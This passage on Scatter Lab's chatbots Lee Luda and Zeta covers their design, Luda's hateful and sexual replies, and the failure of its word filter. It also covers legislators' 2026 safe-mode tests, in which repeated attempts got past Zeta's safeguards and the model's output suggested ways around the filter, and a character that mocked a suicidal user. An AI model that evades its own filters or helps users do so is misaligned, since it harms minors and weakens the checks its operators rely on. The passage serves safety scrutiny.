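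A more direct test is to have people judge the replies, as in the Sensibleness and Specificity Average (SSA), which Google researchers introduced for chatbots in 2020. Judges decide whether each reply makes sense and whether it is specific to the conversation, and the score is the average of the two percentages. A reply such as "I don't know" often makes sense but is rarely specific. Yoon reported that Scatter Lab used SSA judgments to train Luda's selection model, but gave no SSA score for Luda.

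Scatter Lab checked a random sample of Luda 2.0's replies and rated 99.56 percent of them safe, above its 99 percent target. That is about one unsafe reply in 227. *Scatter Lab* (2024), a blog post by VESSL AI, an AI software supplier to the company, said users exchanged an average of 64 messages a day with Luda. If half of those came from Luda, an average user would have received an unsafe reply about once a week.

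### A turn in Zeta

In January 2023, Yoon listed changing a chatbot's persona and style as an unsolved challenge. Zeta depends on doing this for every character.

When someone plays a story, the app gives the model the creator's description of the character and its world, the conversation so far, and the player's new message. The model writes what the character says and does, and the app adds this reply to the conversation for the next turn. Character apps built on language models usually work this way, and Scatter Lab's public descriptions of Zeta are consistent with it.

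Zeta almost certainly doesn't have a separate model for each character. PingPong Studio needed months for each character, whereas Zeta had more than a million characters within half a year. They must share one model or a few models, and their written descriptions make them different.

This largely solves the original Luda's problem with facts. If a character's description includes a fear of dogs, the model receives that information on every turn. Events in the story are harder to keep consistent, because a language model can only process a limited amount of text at once. An app has to drop or summarise the oldest parts of a long story, which matters for a service people use for more than an hour a day.

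It is unclear whether Zeta still runs on Spotwrite-1, the model that Scatter Lab named in mid-2025. 이's report on the visual novel mode, which the company released on 23 September 2026, does not name a model.

For the visual novel mode, the creator enters a description and a reference image, and the AI generates the character's appearance, a set of facial expressions, backgrounds and an introduction. During play, the app changes expressions and backgrounds, and it dresses characters to suit the situation in outfits that creators have registered. The software therefore has to interpret each scene as well as write it, and a mistake is easier to notice when it gives a character the wrong expression.

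### The VTuber complaint

A character consists of a description and an image, so users can easily copy one that belongs to somebody else. In October 2026, the Japanese company ANYCOLOR, which runs the agency Nijisanji, issued a copyright warning over Zeta's use of its VTubers, online performers who appear as animated characters. DoNews' *AI聊天平台Zeta陷VTuber版权争议* (2026) reported that Zeta promised to remove the infringing content but did not say how much there was or when it would be gone. Many characters based on performers from two other groups, hololive and VSPO!, were still available.

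DoNews also reported that advertisements for Zeta on Pixiv, a Japanese art-sharing site, used images of the Nijisanji performer Kuramochi Meruto and others without permission. Pixiv was looking into changing its advertising supplier. This accusation against Scatter Lab is more serious than the one about copied characters, because users upload the characters, but companies are normally responsible for their own advertising. DoNews labelled its report as AI-generated, so it is weak evidence for the details.

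The dispute came at a bad time for Scatter Lab, which by its own account was earning more in Japan than in South Korea. Removing individual characters may not solve the problem, because a user can republish a character under a slightly different name, and a language model may be able to imitate a famous performer from a short description.

### What passed from Pingpong to Zeta

Zeta probably contains little or nothing of the model behind the original Luda. In 2021, Scatter Lab promised to destroy that model, and Asia Business Daily later reported that for Luda 2.0 the company had discarded all the old training data. Scatter Lab also could not simply have continued training the old model, because it was a BERT-type model for comparing text, while Luda Gen1 was a much larger GPT-type model for writing text.

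A connection between Zeta and Luda 2.0 is more plausible. When Zeta opened, Scatter Lab had been running its own generative model for about 18 months and had learned how to train one for informal Korean conversation. It may have developed Spotwrite-1 from Luda Gen1 or from PingPong-1, the small model behind PingPong Studio, but there is no public evidence that it reused either model's code or weights (its parameter values after training).

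Even the relationship between the two earlier models is uncertain. VESSL AI wrote that Scatter Lab built Luda 2.0 on PingPong-1, but Scatter Lab's 2022 announcement named Luda Gen1. Both could be correct if Scatter Lab renamed the model. However, VESSL AI also linked the release to the rise of ChatGPT, which came out a month after Luda 2.0, so its account of 2022 is not very reliable.

Kim Jong-yoon has led Scatter Lab throughout, but it is less clear whether the engineering staff stayed the same. 요즘IT's interview with Hwang Sung-gu as head of technology predates Zeta. *Pingpong AI Research*, the research team's GitHub page, describes a group that worked on open-domain dialogue, meaning conversation about any subject, but does not show whether the same people worked on Zeta.

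The company also changed its practices because of Luda. Its in-house lawyer, Ha Joo-young, said it "could not afford another mistake" and had redefined the product and improved its anonymisation (Moon, 2025, *This is the AI chatbot captivating 1 million Korean teens*).

Scatter Lab reused the Pingpong name for PingPong Studio, but not for Zeta or Spotwrite-1. It is therefore reasonable to call Zeta a product of the company that made Pingpong, but not to say that Zeta runs on Pingpong.

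## Harmful replies and the safeguards against them

Lee Luda insulted several groups in the three weeks it was online. The Korea Times reported that it called disabled people "wrong" and priority seats for pregnant women on public transport "disgusting". When a user asked about lesbians, it replied that it hated them.

Users also harassed Luda sexually. Online forum posts explained how to turn the chatbot into a "sex slave" and included screenshots of sexual conversations, according to The Korea Herald's *CEO says controversial AI chatbot ‘Luda’ will socialize in time* (2021). Lee Jae-woong, a former chief executive of the car-sharing company Socar, blamed the choice of persona. He wrote that women of Luda's age easily become targets of sexual harassment in South Korea, and that developers who had considered this would have chosen a different age and gender.

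Kim Jong-yoon, Scatter Lab's chief executive, defended the chatbot on the company's blog on 8 January 2021, four days before the suspension. He said that he had expected the abuse, that people would harass a chatbot whether it was male or female, and that the female version had been ready first. He added that Luda would take time to socialise properly, as people do. He later told 채 that women in their twenties and thirties had developed Luda. This answers critics who accused the company of misogyny, but not Lee Jae-woong's point about how users would behave. Since Kim said he had expected abuse, the company's poor preparation for it is harder to excuse.

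### What users posted about Luda

Cho, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating How Users Game and Display Conversation with Human-Like Agents*, studied a Luda forum on DC Inside, a Korean site similar to Reddit. They collected posts from 1 to 8 January 2021, before trolls arrived in large numbers, and kept 639 that included a screenshot with messages from both the user and Luda.

The researchers labelled each post twice. They first classified the type of conversation from the screenshot alone, based mainly on the user's messages. They then also read the post's title to decide whether the user was testing Luda and, if so, what for.

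| Label | Category | Posts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Casual chat with a friend | 178 | 27.9% |
| Conversation | Romantic | 89 | 13.9% |
| Conversation | Sexual perversion or harassment | 89 | 13.9% |
| Conversation | Hate speech or controversial issues | 61 | 9.5% |
| Conversation | Introductions and simple games | 55 | 8.6% |
| Conversation | Other | 167 | 26.1% |
| Purpose | No test | 314 | 49.1% |
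| Purpose | Technical test, such as typos or repeated messages | 114 | 17.8% |
| Purpose | Luda's views on social issues | 72 | 11.3% |
| Purpose | Dating simulation, or making Luda submissive | 64 | 10.0% |
| Purpose | Reaction to hate speech or harassment | 54 | 8.5% |
| Purpose | Extracting private information | 21 | 3.3% |

Friendly and romantic conversations together outnumbered hostile ones by 267 to 150. But users chose which conversations to show to other fans, so these counts are a poor guide to how all 820,000 users treated Luda. People tend to post whatever is surprising or funny, and the hostile share may have risen once the trolls arrived.

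In some of the conversations about hate speech or controversial issues, Luda raised the controversial content first. The users had not been testing it, and they were astonished and reported the conversations to the forum. In another case, a user got a sexual response without typing any explicitly harassing words.

In a second paper on the same posts, *Assessing How Users Display Self-Disclosure and Authenticity in Conversation with Human-Like Agents*, the same team (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studied sincerity by comparing the user's attitude in the chat with the attitude in the post's title. They classed 104 users as "double-faced" for being nice to Luda and then mocking it on the forum. Only 49 were positive in both places. Another 82 were sincerely negative, often because Luda had malfunctioned, and 62 were mainly surprised by how it behaved. The attitude of the remaining 342 was unclear.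 The figure of 104 is rough because the researchers agreed least often about who was double-faced.

The double-faced users are a problem for any safeguard that checks only the chat, because their messages to Luda could look friendly. The sincere users had something to lose from the shutdown, as some felt that Luda gave them a connection they did not have with other people. Kim said the company received many letters after the suspension, including one from a user whom Luda had wished a happy birthday when even the user's parents had not.

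### Why the word filter failed

Before the launch, Scatter Lab tested Luda with about 2,000 people for about six months. It picked out biased and violent words from their conversations and blocked Luda from using them. It also made Luda reject certain words from users. Kim told 채 that this was not enough, because the public version talked to about 410 times as many people as the test version.

Jeon Chang-bae, chairman of the Korea Artificial Intelligence Ethics Association, said the company should have run enough simulations and tests before the launch. A larger pilot would have produced a longer list of banned words, but that would have solved only part of the problem.

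Part of the problem was the response database. It almost certainly contained prejudiced remarks that used no banned word, because people write things in private chats that they would not say in public. This would explain why Luda sometimes raised controversial subjects with users who had not provoked it.

Luda could endorse a hateful opinion just by agreeing with a leading question, even when the stored sentence it used as a reply was harmless. Scatter Lab had trained the model on chats between couples, who probably agree with each other more often than strangers do, so it may have learned to favour agreeable replies. Cho and colleagues also observed that Luda often replied as if it enjoyed insults and harassment.

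Word filters also don't account for context. The Korea Herald translated Luda's reply about lesbians as "I really hate them, they look disgusting, and it‘s creepy." The reply doesn't name lesbians, and the woman who originally wrote it may have been talking about insects. A list of slurs would not have caught it. Banning the word "hate" would have blocked it, but would also have blocked harmless complaints. Kim gave a similar example, "I don't like that person", which is discriminatory in some conversations and not in others.

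### Whether Luda learned from its users

Many people compared Luda with Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users of an anonymous forum taught to make racist remarks in 2016. Microsoft shut Tay down within 16 hours. Kim rejected the comparison, saying that Luda did not learn immediately from its conversations and that the company would introduce any such learning gradually, with signals about what was acceptable.

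This is credible because response selection limited Luda to sentences that Scatter Lab had already stored. Users who claimed to have "trained" Luda had probably steered their own chats, since a sexual reply would fit better after several sexual messages. That would not have changed Luda's replies to anyone else.

Kim planned to use hostile messages as training material, with the first results due by the end of March 2021, but the company suspended Luda before then. The faults that users exposed and exploited therefore came from the data and design that Scatter Lab had chosen before the launch.

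### Safeguards for Luda 2.0

For the second version, Scatter Lab planned to have people judge the data in context. Kim said in August 2021 that the company was drawing up a guideline based on government guidance, research on AI ethics and widely shared social norms. Three people would then check whether the data was discriminatory. The company also planned to consult ethics experts and run public beta tests.

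Using three reviewers reduces the effect of one person's prejudices, but even careful reviewers disagree about hate speech. Cho and colleagues measured agreement between three labellers on a scale where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. After four rounds of revising the instructions, agreement reached 0.81 for sexual perversion and harassment but only 0.56 for hate speech and controversial issues. Scatter Lab's reviewers had a different task, but they probably also found sexual content easier to recognise than discrimination.

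Luda 2.0 no longer sent stored sentences, but it could still agree when asked a leading question. Training it to respond well to hostile messages, as Kim had proposed in January 2021, was therefore at least as important as cleaning the data.

Scatter Lab's 99.56 percent safety rating did not directly measure how Luda handled provocation, because most replies in a random sample come from ordinary conversations. The first Luda might also have scored well, since a small share of bad replies was enough to cause the scandal. A better test would have been to have people try to provoke harmful replies and count how often they succeeded.

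### Zeta and the 2025 newspaper test

Zeta is harder to make safe than Luda because its users write the characters. Harmful content can come from a character's description, the player's messages or the model. Zeta is also a storytelling app, and stories have villains, so a character who swears or commits a crime isn't necessarily a fault. It matters more whether the content is suitable for 14-year-olds, the youngest users Zeta accepts.

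A reporter for The Asia Business Daily tried Zeta in April 2025 and found characters that used vulgar language. One, called "Stalker An Sumin", installed a hidden camera in a men's locker room. Another, a runaway girl, could follow the user home. The reporter also typed profanity into a character chat run by Naver Webtoon, a Korean comics platform, and the character asked for more polite language.

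This was one person's impression, without a count of the unsuitable characters, but it showed that an app for teenagers included characters based on crimes. Kim replied that the company would follow its ethical principles and use various safeguards.

### The 2026 checks in safe mode

By October 2026, Zeta had two modes. Safe mode, the default, was meant to block content that Korean law treats as harmful to young people. "Unlimited" mode allowed freer expression, but only for users verified as adults.

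When the office of the legislator Hwang Jung-a tested safe mode using scenarios with characters set as minors, Zeta generated conversations that depicted sexual violence, sexual exploitation and threats based on it. Zeta's detection model blocked about 200 harmful utterances during the test, but repeated attempts weakened some of the safeguards and other harmful utterances got through. 강 reported that Hwang's office withheld details of the workarounds to prevent misuse.

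The 200 blocked utterances show that the detection model was working and that the model writing the story kept producing harmful text. They do not give a success rate, because the number of harmful utterances that got through is not public. After some blocks, the writing model's output even included ways to avoid the filter. Scatter Lab therefore needed to change how the model wrote as well as improve the filter that checked its output.

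Kim Sun-min, a legislator from the Rebuilding Korea Party, presented another check at a parliamentary hearing on 12 October. Her office had used an account without adult verification and turned safe mode on. An AI character mocked a user who brought up suicide, and the story continued to a death and a memorial scene. *[2026 국감] AI 캐릭터챗, 보호모드 켜도 '자살 조롱'* (안 and 서, 2026) describes her criticism of Zeta and two other apps, Crack and 바이어스, but does not specify which app produced the reply. The check is therefore evidence about character chat in general, and not necessarily about Zeta.

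Zeta already referred users to a counselling service when it repeatedly detected expressions about suicide or self-harm. It also displayed a permanent notice that the other party was an AI. A referral can help a user in distress, but a character can still give a cruel reply before the referral appears.

### What Scatter Lab promised

Scatter Lab said it took the results of Hwang's check seriously and had immediately strengthened its detection and blocking. It also introduced staged sanctions for users who repeatedly triggered the filter in the same scenario. The app would first warn them, then stop the conversation, and finally reset it. The sanctions address the weakness Hwang's office found, because a user who can try only a few times is less likely to get past the filter by persisting.

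The company promised further measures for the last quarter of 2026, including monthly red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make the system misbehave. The table gives the latest reported status of each measure.

| Measure | Deadline | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger detection and blocking in safe mode | 18 October | Rolling out on 12 October |
| Warning, stop and reset | 18 October | Rolling out on 12 October |
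| Model that writes for the user's age and refuses to help evade the filter | End of 2026 | Promised on 12 October |
| New detection model that considers context | End of 2026 | Promised on 12 October |
| Monthly red-team tests | End of 2026 | Promised on 12 October |
| Teenage limits of three hours a day and 100,000 won a month | End of 2026 | Still planned on 17 November |
| Age ratings for content | End of 2026 | Still planned on 17 November |

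Only the first two measures had therefore started by the company's own account, and the teenage limits were not yet in force in mid-November.

The limits are for users aged 19 or under, according to 이데일리's *제타, 미성년 성적 유해 논란…청소년 하루 3시간·월 10만원 제한 추진* (2026). Zeta will suggest a break as a user approaches three hours in a day, and will then end the session. Three hours a day is about 90 hours a month, while the higher estimate for the average user is 74 hours. If teenagers use Zeta about as much as everyone else, the limit will affect only the heaviest users.

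Wrtn Technologies announced that its app Crack will have the same two limits from early 2027. Users will be able to exceed them with a guardian's consent.

Time limits also do nothing about what happens within the three hours. Critics cited by 최 and 장 wanted systems that detect when a conversation is becoming dangerous over many messages, even if each message looks acceptable. They also wanted companies to check ages accurately and stop teenagers from using a second account to avoid the limits.

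On 17 November, Scatter Lab announced a Trust & Safety team that Kim Jong-yoon leads himself. The company said it would assign half of its main AI developers to models that check content and conversations. The team will check the story settings that users publish when a creator writes them, when they are released and when the app shows them to other users. A separate model will monitor the conversations, as 이 (2026), in *[AI는 지금] '19금' 캐릭터챗 심의 초읽기…업계, 청소년 보호 고삐* reported. Both checks are necessary because a player can take an innocent setting in a harmful direction.

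### Questions in parliament

The National Assembly's science and broadcasting committee summoned Kim in 2025 over sexual and violent content in Zeta, but the hearing broke down before anyone could question him. In 2026, the same committee summoned him for 12 October and the education committee for 23 October. He missed both hearings because of business trips abroad, 이 reported. Scatter Lab announced the teenage limits on 12 October, the day of the first hearing he missed.

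Hwang thanked the company for admitting the problem and responding quickly, but said that someone had to keep checking whether the safeguards worked. She also wanted the government to advise startups on AI safety.

Lee Ju-hee, another Democratic Party legislator, asked for a law requiring age checks and parental consent. She cited a survey on AI chatbots in general by the children's charity ChildFund Korea. It found that 52 percent of teenagers who had asked a chatbot about self-harm, violence or sexual subjects had received a specific answer. Kim Jong-cheol, the head of South Korea's media regulator, agreed in principle and promised to work on changes to the law, according to 안 and 서 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 이주희 "청소년 AI 챗봇 제타, 보호장치 시급"…김종철 "법 개정·보완 노력*.

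Existing procedures were slow. According to Kim Sun-min, 76 of 119 complaints about AI character chat were still under review, and some had been waiting for 494 days.

### Removal from the App Store

Scatter Lab announced on 7 November that new users could no longer download Zeta from Apple's App Store, though people who had downloaded it before could reinstall it. The company believes the restriction is related to user-protection standards in overseas markets, but says Apple has not given it a specific reason.

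Apple had recently tightened its rules. On 16 October, it clarified that developers must prevent and remove AI-generated sexual images of people who have not consented, and warned that it could remove apps that failed to do so. In early November, it announced a minimum age rating of 18 for apps in which a virtual companion exchanges romantic or sexual content with the user. The age rule took effect on 16 November, and developers have until 12 January 2027 to declare whether it applies to their apps.

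Zeta was removed nine days before the age rule took effect, so that rule alone is a poor explanation. The October rules are a more plausible cause, but the evidence is circumstantial. Three similar apps, PolyBuzz, Tipsy Chat and Chai, reportedly disappeared from the store between 15 and 22 October, 이 noted, but nobody has confirmed that Apple removed them as a penalty. Wrtn's apps stayed available, so Apple was not removing every character-chat app.

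Wrtn plans to raise Crack's minimum age on Apple devices from 15 to 18. A higher App Store age rating for Zeta would do little to keep teenagers out while they can use the web version, where Scatter Lab has to check ages itself.

### The review of character chat as harmful to youth

South Korea's commission for broadcasting and online content standards is considering whether to designate character-chat services as media harmful to youth. Korean law bars people under 19 from media with this designation. The commission met 15 operators in October and told them about sexual images and conversations it had found on some services. *AI 채팅서 성적 대화·선정적 캐릭터 확산...11월 심의* (박, 2026) reported on 21 October that the formal review would begin in November.

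The commission asked operators to separate adult content from general content and to detect harmful text in both users' messages and the AI's replies. It also wanted them to verify ages through a method such as mobile-phone identification, because a child can easily enter a false date of birth.

By 17 November, the commission had sent advance notices to Scatter Lab, Wrtn and other operators and was collecting their comments. It planned to consider all the cases together and had not reached a decision. If it designated all of Zeta, Scatter Lab would have to exclude most of its 380,000 monthly users aged 19 or under. If it designated only particular content, those users could stay, but only if the company could reliably keep that content out of safe mode.
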